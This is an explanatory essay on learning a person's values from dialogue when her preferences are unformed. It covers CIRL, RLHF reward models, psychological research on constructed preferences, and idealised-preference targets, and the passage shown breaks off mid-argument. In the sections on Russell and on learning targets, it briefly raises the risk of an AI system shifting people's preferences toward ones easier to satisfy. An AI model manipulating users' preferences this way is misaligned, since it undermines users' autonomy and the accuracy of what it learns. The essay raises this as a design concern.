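# Learning a person's values from dialogue when their preferences are not yet formed

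## Preferences, values and what a learning system tries to learn

Value learning means building an AI system that infers what people want or value and acts on it, instead of following a goal that a programmer fixed in advance. The system may infer this from a person's behaviour, choices between options, or answers in a conversation. Most methods treat the person's preferences as already there to be discovered, and use each observation to reduce the system's uncertainty about them.

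Mara, an invented person used as an example throughout, does not fit that picture well. She has been offered a better-paid job in another city, but her partner wants to stay where they are. She asks an AI assistant for help, and it sensibly starts by trying to find out what she wants. But Mara has not made up her mind. What she wants by Friday could depend on a talk with her partner on Wednesday, or on whether the assistant asks first about the salary or about the friends she would leave behind. What would it mean, then, for a system to learn what she wants?

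### Preferences and values

Here, a preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that preferring A to B can mean being disposed to choose A, liking A more, or judging A better all things considered. Mara might like the new city more, judge that she ought to stay, and still sign the contract when the recruiter calls. Economists mostly infer preferences from choices and call them revealed preferences. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) contrasts these with ideal preferences, the ones a person would have if she were rational and informed.

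A value is something a person considers important across many situations, and it gives them reasons for particular preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) summarises Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, in which values are beliefs, closely linked to emotions, that guide which actions people choose. People rank their values by importance, and adults' values tend to stay the same. Mara firmly values both work that she is good at and the life she has built with her partner. She can still have no preference between moving and staying, because these values favour different choices and she has not settled how much each should count in this decision.

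A utility function gives every option a score, with higher scores for the options a person prefers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any ranking that obeys certain axioms can be represented this way. One axiom, completeness, requires that for any two options the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A reward function, the version common in machine learning, scores single states and actions, and the utility of a whole course of events is the sum of those scores. Elicitation is getting a person to express preferences or values through questions, examples or comparisons. Librarians do this in the reference interview. As *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes it, the librarian treats a patron's first request as provisional and keeps probing until the two of them have worked out what the patron needs.

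Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, rarely distinguish preferences from values. Smart and colleagues started with four heavily cited papers on learning from human preferences or feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 that discuss value alignment more than in passing. Two annotators read each paper and answered thirteen questions about it. They found that 79% of the papers neither define nor describe "values". Preferences stand in for values in 82% of the papers, while 9% start from principles. Some form of utility maximisation appears in 87%, and 53% treat values as static.

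The 79% is more striking than it looks, since every paper in the sample had passed a filter for treating values as a central concern. The 82% and the 87% need some discounting, because papers that cite the founding works on preference learning will lean towards preferences and rewards. The 53% is weak, because the annotators agreed only 51% of the time on whether a paper treats values as static or dynamic, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.13 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, 1 is perfect). They agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines values (kappa 0.22) and 85.5% of the time on whether preferences stand in for values (kappa 0.47). Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85%, but the fifteen rows of their table average about 70%. So substituting preferences for values looks like a real habit of the field, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is mistaken. This count cannot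 establish how many researchers also take values to be fixed.

### An objective that only the human knows

The formal methods are a better place to look for the assumption of fixity, because there the authors have to write it down.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and the system learns behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the reverse problem of observing behaviour, assuming it is optimal, and inferring the reward function that would explain it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the problem interactive by defining value alignment as a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward. A parameter θ, which they define as static, determines that reward. The human observes θ before the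 first move, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over it.

In their toy example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human puts weight θ on each paperclip and 1 − θ on each staple. She moves first and can make two items; the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, which are worth slightly more to her. A robot that took this at face value would conclude that she favours staples and make 90 of them, worth 0.51 × 90 = 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 of reward on her own turn, but the robot infers that she values both almost equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, so both players do better when she uses her turn to teach the robot.

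She can teach because she knows θ. If the new job and the life with her partner replace paperclips and staples, Mara has nothing to signal with her first move. The human's knowledge of θ also makes these games easier to solve, so a later version could not drop it without loss. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to solve them with exponentially less computation by exploiting the fact that the human is "a full information agent".

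Stuart Russell, a co-author of all three works, generalises the idea in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. He proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what those are, and that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. The uncertainty is meant to make the machine safer. If it is unsure what people want, it has an incentive to let them switch it off, because their reaching for the switch is evidence that it has got something wrong. Russell assumes that the human knows the payoff only "in the basic version", and he cites an extension to humans who do not know their own preferences. He separately lists the plasticity of preferences among the open problems. Part of that problem is how to avoid giving AI systems an incentive to change people's preferences to ones that are easier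 to satisfy.

### Training a reward model from comparisons

The approach reached large-scale practice through reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes its method as an instance of the cooperative game in which the human can act only by stating preferences. An agent plays a video game or controls a simulated robot. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one. A neural network called the reward model learns to score behaviour so that its scores predict these choices. The agent then trains to earn high scores, which produces new clips to compare. Contractors took three to five seconds on average per comparison, and the experiments with human feedback needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. With language models,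 people compare two responses to the same prompt instead of two clips.

What connects scores to answers is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. If option A has score $r_A$ and option B has score $r_B$, the probability that the person picks A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. Suppose Mara compared *move* and *stay* four times, on different days and in slightly different words, and picked *move* three times. The best fit gives *move* a probability of 3/4, which requires a score difference of ln 3, or about 1.10. Scores of 1.10 and 0 fit just as well as 101.10 and 100, because the formula uses only the difference. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which describes the training as logistic regression on reward differences,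 warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility.

This model treats the one time she picked *stay* as noise. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives each item a latent strength and treats the observed answers as a noisy reflection of it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) likewise reads the formula as describing how an unreliable judge produces answers from an underlying utility function. To allow for slips, Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, so even an enormous difference in score predicts the favoured answer only 95% of the time.

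If Mara picks each plan twice, the best-fitting difference is zero, and the model predicts that she is equally likely to choose either. It would predict the same for someone who had said four times that the plans were equally good, because Christiano and colleagues recorded that answer as half a vote for each side. Their contractors could also say that they were unable to compare the clips, but the researchers left those answers out of the database, so the reward model was not trained on them. The more recent *PrefMoE* (2026) lets an annotator mark the first option, the second, or a tie, which counts as 0.5, but has no separate label for being unable to decide.

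### Unstated, undiscovered and unformed

Two answers each way could come from several different states of mind. Mara might be indifferent, which is a settled attitude. She would then rank the plans equally and accept a coin toss, and a small rise in salary would decide it. Or she might have a ranking and make mistakes in reporting it. If she picks *move* three times in four over the long run, four answers will still split evenly about one time in five. Asking more often corrects this kind of random error, because the mistakes average out. She might also have what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a preferential gap, where she neither prefers one option nor considers them equal. In their example, which is close to Mara's case, someone must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. Preferences with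 such gaps are incomplete, and no single scale of scores can represent them.

None of this yet says what is missing when a system does not know what Mara wants. Three different things can be missing.

She will not take any job that puts her on call at weekends. She knows this and would say so if asked, but the assistant has not asked, so her preference is *unstated*. In *ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents shop and book travel for simulated users, a buyer of running shoes likewise does not mention a size until the agent asks.

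She would also rather have a four-day week than the full rise in salary. Nobody has ever offered her one, so it has not occurred to her, and she would not mention it if the assistant asked what she wanted from the contract. This preference is *undiscovered*. She has it in the sense that she would recognise it immediately if shown the two contracts side by side, but she cannot yet report it. In *ACCORD*, the shoe buyer does not know that carbon-fibre plates exist until the agent mentions a shoe that has them, and then wants them. Asking directly does not reveal such a preference, so the agent has to show the user the relevant facts.

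Mara may not yet have a preference about whether to move at all. Suppose that she would favour moving if the assistant asked her to picture her working life in ten years, but would favour staying if it asked whom she would ring after a bad day. Suppose also that she would stand by either conclusion afterwards. Then neither question would reveal a ranking that the other missed. Her preference is *unformed*, meaning that what she comes to want depends on what happens next, including the dialogue itself. Asking more often helps with random error, but it does not help in the same way here, because each further question may change the preference that the system is trying to measure.

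In the case just described, different reasonable ways of reflecting lead Mara to two different preferences, so there is no single fact about what she would want after enough informed reflection. If they all led her to the same preference, a sceptic would be right to say that her unformed preference was only one she had yet to discover. Whether real decisions are often like Mara's is an empirical question, and psychologists who argue that people construct preferences as they choose have experiments that bear on it.

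Researchers who model users with gaps in their preferences have so far mostly modelled preferences that already exist but are undiscovered, even when they describe them as being formed. *ACCORD* describes some preferences as not formed at the start, but they are already written in a script that tells the simulated user to reveal them only if the agent mentions the relevant feature. *Beyond expert users* (2026) departs from earlier work in which users hold complete preferences from the first turn. Its simulated users start with preferences on only some features of a product and form more as they learn. But each user has a latent target item from the beginning, which determines the value they will prefer on every feature they come to consider. Fixing preferences in advance is convenient because a benchmark needs an answer to score against, but the task is still hard. The best of the five models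 in *ACCORD*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (since superseded), satisfied all of a user's preferences less than 30% of the time, and preferences that emerge mid-conversation were among the hardest.

*DiscoverLLM* (2026), a framework for training assistants to help users find out what they intend, is the most open about the distinction between discovering an intent and constructing one. It models discovery, so the assistant can bring up only possibilities towards which the user is already disposed. It also assumes that users never go back on an intent they have discovered. The paper adds that real users may start with no direction and build their intents entirely through the interaction, which would give the assistant more influence over those intents.

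## How to tell a settled preference from an unsettled one

A person's preference between two options is settled if they already rank one above the other and would give the same ranking under any fair wording of the question. When Mara tells the assistant she wants to take the job, she may be reporting a ranking she has held for weeks or one she formed in the few seconds after the question, and her words would be the same either way. Psychologists and economists have disagreed for half a century about how often people's preferences are settled, and their experiments suggest ways for an assistant to check whether a particular preference is.

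### Evidence that people build answers when asked

People should rank two things the same way whether they choose between them or put a price on each. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found that they often do not. Students chose between paired gambles and later priced each gamble separately. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs were almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students (73%) put the higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the work with real money in 1979, hoping to discredit it, and found the same reversals.

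The usual explanation is that the form of the question directs attention. Someone asked to price a bet starts from the dollars on offer and adjusts too little for the odds, while someone asked to choose between bets looks first at the chance of winning. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, concluded that people often make up their preferences while answering. James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne (1998), in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, described how people with limited attention pick a strategy to suit the task, such as comparing options on one important feature or trying to add everything up. People want an accurate answer, but they also want to save effort and avoid painful trade-offs. Weighing a career against a partner is painful, so Mara might decide by salary because salaries are easy to compare.

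In *Value Elicitation*, Baruch Fischhoff (1991) argues that the right way to ask depends on how developed a person's values are. People with articulated values have an answer ready for almost any question, so the interviewer only has to ask clearly. People with only basic values must work out what those values imply for the question, so asking once gets a first attempt. An interviewer who overestimates how developed someone's values are records a guess as a considered view, while one who underestimates it helps so much that the person adopts the interviewer's perspective. Fischhoff thought people were most likely to have articulated values on familiar questions whose consequences they had lived with. Mara has never moved away from a partner before, so she is less likely to have an articulated value about doing so.

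The best-known evidence concerns prices. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for the last two digits of their social security number in dollars. They then asked each student for the most they would pay, and some of the answers led to real sales. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. They seem to have known which device they preferred, but not what either was worth to them in dollars.

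In another experiment by Ariely and colleagues, participants heard an unpleasant noise, said whether they would hear it again for a given sum, and then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear more. Those who first considered 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, and those who first considered 10 cents asked for 40. The two groups' prices did not converge over nine rounds. In a later version, everyone considered 10, 50 and 90 cents, in rising or falling order, each with a different noise. For the third noise, people who had started at 90 cents and just considered 10 asked for 63 cents, while those who had started at 10 and just considered 90 asked for 45. Ariely and colleagues infer that people keep their later answers consistent with their first, even when the first was arbitrary. If so, consistent answers are poor evidence that a preference existed before the first question.

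These anchors changed the prices people gave, but a question can also change how people rank their options, which is what a preference is. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2005) reports three studies in which some people did not know whether an experience was good or bad even after sampling it. Some students were asked whether they would pay to hear their professor read poetry, and others whether they would listen if he paid them. The question they were asked influenced whether they then treated the reading as a pleasure or a chore. It therefore changed how they ranked going against not going, though probably few of them cared much either way.

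*Query theory* offers a mechanism. *Aspects of Endowment* (Johnson, Häubl and Keinan, 2007) proposes that people settle a choice by asking themselves questions one at a time. The first question brings up the most and richest answers, which then make it harder to recall answers to the next. The paper applies this to the endowment effect, the finding that people who own a mug demand more for it than others would pay. The researchers scored people's lists of thoughts from −1 to 1, where 1 means that every thought in favour of the mug came before every thought against it. Sellers scored 0.62 and buyers 0.26. When the researchers told people to start from the other side, the price gap shrank or disappeared. This is better evidence than the lists alone, because it shows that changing the order changed the prices. By the same logic, if the assistant begins with what Mara would gain from the job,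 she should find more reasons to go and have more trouble remembering her reasons to stay.

People can also fail to notice when someone reverses their answer. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs, asked which face was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On three of the fifteen pairs, they used sleight of hand to give the person the rejected face instead. Participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps, a failure the researchers call *choice blindness*. Some justified their choice with details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) secretly reversed the wording of two statements in a survey of moral opinions after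 people had rated them. Of 160 people, 69% accepted at least one reversed answer as their own, and many argued for it.

Someone who misses a swap may still have had a mild preference and forgotten it, which is easy with two similar strangers' faces. Forgetting is a less plausible explanation for the morality survey results, because people were arguing about some of the topics at the time. Both studies seriously weaken the idea that explaining a view fluently shows that the speaker already held it.

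### The case for preferences that were there already

Plott accepted that the reversals were real but disputed what they meant. In his *discovered preference hypothesis* of 1996, people facing an unfamiliar task choose impulsively at first. With practice, feedback and something at stake, their choices come to reflect stable preferences they had all along. On this view, much of the evidence that preferences are constructed comes from studying people who were new to the task.

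Markets make a good test because they offer practice and something at stake. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave mugs to a random half of their participants and let everyone trade. About half the mugs should have started with the people who valued them least, so about half should have changed hands. Fewer did every time, even when participants had opportunities to learn. When participants instead traded tokens whose cash value the experimenters had fixed, the amount of trade matched the prediction, so the cost and trouble of trading cannot explain the result. In a reply, Plott and Kathryn Zeiler (2005) gave participants thorough training, paid practice and anonymity, and the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices for mugs disappeared.

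It is still unclear how much practice is enough. Plott expects answers to settle with practice, but so do Ariely and colleagues, because each new answer follows the precedent of the last. To tell the two explanations apart, one has to give people different starting points and see whether their answers converge. The answers of Plott and Zeiler's buyers and sellers converged, but those of the people pricing noises did not. Even if Mara has a preference that repeated practice at moving house would reveal, she will probably make this decision only once.

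Itamar Simonson (2008) made a different objection in *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?*. Laboratory studies of how preferences are constructed tend to use options that people find nearly equal, where a change of wording or an extra option can tip the choice. They are weaker evidence of whether somebody will like the thing once she lives with it. A shopper may pick the medium pillow because it sits between soft and firm, but whether she finds it comfortable will still depend on her neck. Simonson argued that people have *inherent preferences* that can lie dormant until they meet the right object, and that these explain why a new kind of product can delight people who could never have described it. Mara, for example, had never considered a four-day week, and her delight on seeing the contract is hard to explain by how the assistant phrased the offer.

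Most researchers take a middle position, which *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) describes as the view that people construct their preferences when they are new to a kind of choice. On this view, Mara can have a settled preference about weekend work, which she has done, and an unsettled one about life in a city where she has never lived.

Some of the evidence that people construct their preferences has also weakened. Anchoring on factual estimates replicates well, but *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) describes the results for preferences as inconsistent. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) pooled 53 studies of the prices people would pay or accept and found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies had reported. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a broader meta-analysis, still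 finds a large effect after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. But it reports reduced or absent effects when the anchor is a random number. Social security numbers are random anchors, so the threefold difference in keyboard prices is probably not typical.

That is only partly reassuring for a dialogue. Maniadis and his co-authors found larger effects when people had reason to think the anchor was informative, and in studies outside the laboratory. If an assistant mentions the usual pay rise for people who relocate, Mara has reason to think that figure is informative. She may be right to take it into account, so it is hard to tell how much of any change in her answer is bias.

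Studies in which choosing seems to change liking have a more basic problem. In the standard design, people rate several items, choose between two they rated alike, and then rate everything again. The chosen item usually goes up and the rejected one down. M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that this can happen even when nobody's liking changes. Suppose someone likes one poster at 6 out of 10 and another at 5, but mistakenly rates both 5.5 at first. She will usually choose the poster she likes more. Her second ratings will tend towards 6 and 5, so choosing will seem to have created a one-point gap. Chen and Risen had some people rate everything twice before choosing, and a gap still opened between the items they later chose and those they rejected.

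Their objection invalidates the uncorrected effect sizes from decades of studies, but not the effect itself. Maya Enisman, Hila Shpitzer and Tali Kleiman (2021) pooled studies that corrected for the artefact and still found that choosing between options changes how much people like them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews this literature and reports that the change happens most when the initial preference is weak or uncertain. Mara is in this state, so an assistant that presses her for a provisional answer may strengthen whichever answer she happens to give.

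### The same moral question, many times over

Laboratory demonstrations show what can change people's answers. Measuring how often answers change when nobody is trying to change them requires asking the same people the same question repeatedly. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) did this with decisions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. In the larger of its two studies, each case described the patients by features such as years of life they would gain, time on the waiting list and number of elderly dependents. Participants judged 60 cases a session for up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six cases came back twice in every session, with the patients sometimes swapping sides and the features in a new order to make the cases harder to recognise. The analysis covers the 52 people who gave at least 300 answers.

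Stability is the share of a person's answers to a case that match the answer she gave more often. It cannot fall below 50%, and someone who answered twenty times by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average. On the three cases where almost everyone agreed, stability was at least 99%. On the three where participants disagreed with one another, it averaged 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9%. Some people gave the same answer every time and others split evenly, and only five of the 52 were fully consistent on all six cases. In the smaller study, with 19 people, stability on the three harder cases ranged from 89.7% to 95.3%.

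A stability of 86% may make a single answer seem more reliable than it is. The averages and standard deviations in the paper imply that two randomly chosen answers from the same person on the same disputed case would conflict about one time in five. The paper cites similar results from an earlier study by Philipp Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, in which 8–20% of participants changed sides on trolley-style dilemmas.

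Carelessness does not explain the pattern well. A window asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. On the disputed cases, they took longer over answers that departed from their usual one (13.7 seconds against 9.1 in one case). Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers, which scored each patient using that person's own weights on the features. The difference between the two patients' scores was the best predictor of stability. Answers were less stable when the scores were closer, with a correlation of 0.43 on the disputed cases. This is roughly what the model's assumption of a fixed ranking plus noise predicts. Boerstler and colleagues point out that it also fits indifference, and it would fit people who worked out an answer afresh each time.

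They then trained a separate statistical model on each session and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs of patients. Two models from the same person agreed 79.6% of the time on average, and models of two different people agreed 73.4% of the time. The first figure understates how consistent people are, because fitting a model to only 60 answers introduces error. When the researchers trained models on answers generated by a perfectly consistent rule for the same cases, the models agreed only 88.6% of the time. About half of the apparent disagreement within a person therefore comes from the fitting.

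Unstable answers could mean that people vary around a fixed view or that their view changes. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the design with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. The patients now differed on up to eight features. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly split.

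Agreement between models from two sessions fell as the gap between the sessions grew, which noise alone should not cause. The correlation was only −0.12, so there is some drift over two weeks, but it is slight for most people. Keswani and colleagues also divided participants at the median on two measures, the steadiness of their answers and the steadiness of the models of those answers. A neural network trained on a person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the group below the median on both measures than for the steadiest group. The error for the less steady group also grew as more time passed after training, significantly in three of four comparisons.

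Many of the steadier participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went by. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a system should learn from their later answers, or they may have been tired, in which case it should trust the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues say that a record of choices cannot distinguish these explanations, and they recommend collecting people's reasons as well. Both studies used laypeople with nothing at stake and lasted days, so they provide little evidence about how often a person changes her mind on a decision that will shape her own life.

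### Tests an assistant could use

Before testing whether Mara's preference is settled, the assistant should give her the facts relevant to the choice. If she changes her answer on learning that the job comes with a four-day week, she is ranking a different option, so the change doesn't show that her preference was unsettled.

**Asking again later** can help show whether Mara's preference is settled. A changed answer is a reason to doubt that it is, provided that nothing relevant happened in between. If she talked to her partner on Wednesday, the assistant has to ask about that first. A repeated answer is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone with no leaning would repeat herself half the time. If her answers disagree as often after a day as after a month, that suggests noise around a fixed leaning, while disagreement that grows with the interval suggests drift. The kidney researchers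 could hide their repeats among dozens of other cases, but Mara will recognise her own dilemma and may repeat herself to seem consistent. The assistant could instead ask about another city with a similar job and a similar distance from her partner.

The assistant could **reverse the order** of the reasons it discusses, starting with Mara's reasons for staying on one day and her reasons for going on another. If her conclusion follows whichever came first, the order is influencing her more than it would if her preference were settled. If her conclusion stays the same, her preference has withstood one kind of pressure. But the second conversation is not a fresh test, because the first may have set a precedent for it. An assistant with many users could randomise the order and learn which questions are sensitive to it on average. Its designers would then know which questions to ask with care,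 but not whether Mara had made up her mind.

An assistant can test whether a preference is settled by rewording the question or changing its form. As Kanwal and Tran recount, people judge the same medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate. Following Lichtenstein and Slovic, the assistant could ask Mara to choose and, separately, ask what rise in pay would make the move worthwhile. If she chooses to stay but names a rise of $5,000 when the offer is $8,000, her answers conflict. The assistant has no reason to treat either answer as her real preference, so it should show her both. If her answers agree, that is fairly good evidence of a settled preference, since the two forms of question tend to bias answers in different directions. Different wordings have to describe the same option, though. "Leaving your partner behind" and "trying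 a year apart" are different plans, and Mara can consistently reject one and accept the other. A learning model can also vary the wording systematically to estimate how likely each explanation of her answers is.

The assistant should let people answer "I don't know", because some people who are forced to choose will give an opinion they don't hold. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs*, George Bishop and colleagues (1980) asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the government should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. About a third gave a view, but far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had one. If Mara says she doesn't know, the assistant learns something that a forced choice would have hidden. She may still be indifferent, unable to compare the two lives, or too tired to think about it tonight. If a small rise in the salary on offer doesn't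 decide it, she was not indifferent, because any improvement would then have been enough. If she states a preference instead, that is weaker evidence that she has one, because some people dislike admitting that they have no view.

**Asking for reasons.** Given the choice-blindness experiments, a good explanation doesn't prove that Mara held her view before she explained it. Reasons are more useful for interpreting a change. If she wanted to stay on Monday and wants to go on Friday, "my partner's firm has an office there" gives the assistant a fact to take into account, whereas "I just feel differently" could reflect either noise or drift. But asking for reasons can also change what someone prefers. *Introspecting about Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson et al., 1993) reports that students who analysed their reasons before choosing a poster to take home chose different kinds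 of poster from other students, and were less happy with them three weeks later. To learn what Mara already prefers, the assistant should therefore ask for her preference before asking for her reasons.

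## What to aim at when the preference does not yet exist

If Mara has no settled preference between moving and staying, the assistant cannot aim at her ranking of them, but it still needs a target for its estimates to match. Philosophers and AI researchers have suggested several: what she would want if she were better informed, the values she already has, the decision she is about to make, the person she is becoming, or the conduct of a good assistant.

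### Conditions for a learning target

A target suits a learning system only if it meets three conditions. First, it must be *independent* of the assistant's actions. T(a), the value of the target when the assistant takes action a, must be the same for every available action. Otherwise the assistant can make a wrong estimate right by changing Mara. Second, there must be *evidence* for the target, so that some observation is more probable if the target is "move" than if it is "stay". Third, *error* must be possible, so that the assistant's estimate might not match the target even when it has followed its method perfectly.

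The weight θ in the paperclip game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues meets all three conditions. The robot cannot alter it, the human's first move is evidence of it, and a robot that misreads that move will be wrong about the weight. Among other candidates, "what Mara will say on Friday" fails on independence, because the assistant will be talking to her until then. "What Mara would want if she had grown up in the other city" fails on evidence, because hardly anything she says now bears on it. "Whatever result this fixed questionnaire gives" fails on error, because once she has filled it in, the assistant can no longer be wrong about the result.

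The last failure is that a designer who defines Mara's preference as the questionnaire's result has no reason to write a better questionnaire. David Enoch illustrates this problem with a watch, in an argument that *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) describes and answers. People change a watch's battery because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would not be a problem.

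These three conditions make something learnable, but a good target also has to matter to Mara's decision. The number of cousins she has meets all three, yet the assistant should not base its advice on it.

### What she would want if she were fully informed

Philosophers including Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton have tied what is good for a person to what she would want for herself if she knew all the relevant facts and could vividly imagine her options. This informed version of the person is her *ideal adviser*. The view is appealing because it accounts for the fact that people can be wrong about what to want. In Sobel's example, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and does not know that the marriage would be miserable.

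Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a version for a very advanced AI acting on behalf of humanity. According to Arbital's encyclopaedia entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI would do what people would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and more self-control. It would act only to the extent that most people would want the same things under those conditions. The idea has lasted, but according to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered the essay obsolete almost as soon as he had published it, because it conflated the procedure an AI should start with and a description of a good world to live in.

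A comment under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, apparently by Yudkowsky, explains how extrapolation could work for one person. The AI builds a model that predicts the person's decisions. If she is about to drink a glass of bleach that she thinks is water, an accurate model predicts that she will drink it. If the AI can separate what she ultimately wants from what she believes, it can replace her beliefs with its own more accurate ones and run the model again, which now predicts that she would ask for water. Mara, similarly, might not know that the firm offering her a job is about to close its new office. If she wants the job for its security, correcting that belief is enough to predict that she would turn it down.

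Idealising a person's values works when her goals are clear and only her beliefs are wrong. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) lists eight kinds of mistake that idealisation might fix, and only one has this simple form. The others involve conflicts between desires, principles and intuitions, and learning more facts does not settle which should take priority. He contrasts people with an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximise paperclips" into a slot. They could make it cleverer and check that the slot had not changed. A human has no such slot, so nobody can hold her values fixed while improving everything else.

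Suppose someone does specify a process P for Mara, such as two visits to the city, a month of reading and three long talks with her partner. Let f(P) be what she would prefer after going through P, starting as she is on Monday morning. This target meets the three conditions reasonably well. Nothing the assistant says on Tuesday can change it, because it depends on what P would have done to her from Monday onwards. The first week of P, or the experience of similar people who went through it, is evidence about it. The assistant's prediction of it could also be wrong.

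There is less evidence to go on as the process becomes more ideal, since nobody has ever had full information. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain, who recommends filling the world with intricate machines of light and mirrors for reasons he cannot explain to the original Carlsmith. Choosing between that world and one full of happy puppies, Carlsmith does not know whether his adviser has seen something precious or gone mad.

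### Objections to the ideal adviser

Connie Rosati doubts that people should care what such an adviser wants, and also that such an adviser could exist. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper of the same year, explains the first doubt with the example of a woman who bluntly points out her friends' faults. To fully understand the situation, her adviser must be able to feel what the friends feel. But if the woman lacks empathy, she may not care what the adviser wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary self craves it.

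Rosati's other doubt is about comparing whole lives. Sobel defends idealisation by likening it to tasting ice cream, where cleaning the palate and varying the order of the flavours give a person a more accurate idea of each. But the flavour someone eats does not usually change her tastes, whereas ten years as an ambitious executive might give Mara different tastes from ten years near her partner and old friends. To appreciate both lives fully, her adviser would have to take on the character Mara would develop in each, and Rosati doubts that anyone so changeable would have a character of her own on which to base a preference between them.

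Sobel raised a similar problem in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* in 1994, before he wrote his defence of idealisation. If the adviser learns about the two lives from reports, she misses what they are like from the inside. If she lives through them in turn, the first colours her experience of the second, so the order matters. If she forgets the first before starting the second, it is unclear how she can compare them at the end. The commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, replies that having lived a life may not be the right qualification for judging it. A heroin addict thinks heroin is an excellent idea, and the commenter does not want his extrapolated self to count that craving as a reason. He would rather have the model predict how he would judge each future by his current values. This avoids the problem of order, but it depends on the person's current values, and Mara's have not settled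 the question.

David Velleman's objection applies even to modest processes. In Brandt's method, a person represents the relevant facts to herself repeatedly and vividly. Velleman (1988) objected that she can represent the same facts in many ways, with different effects on what she wants. She can think of the distance between the two cities as 300 miles, as four hours on a train, or as an empty chair at dinner on a Tuesday. All three descriptions are true and two of them are vivid, so telling her to be vivid doesn't settle which one she should use.

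Norlin thinks Rosati has shown that the ideal adviser is puzzling, but not that she is impossible. He also points out that Rosati's arguments apply to an adviser who knows everything about the options, and may not apply to one who knows everything the person herself is capable of knowing. That seems right, and this more modest adviser suits an assistant better. Mara can recognise herself in someone who has visited the city, slept well and talked to her partner. But there are many modest processes like this, and they may lead to different preferences.

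### Whoever picks the process helps to pick the answer

The difficulty for any target of the form f(P) can be written as a short argument:

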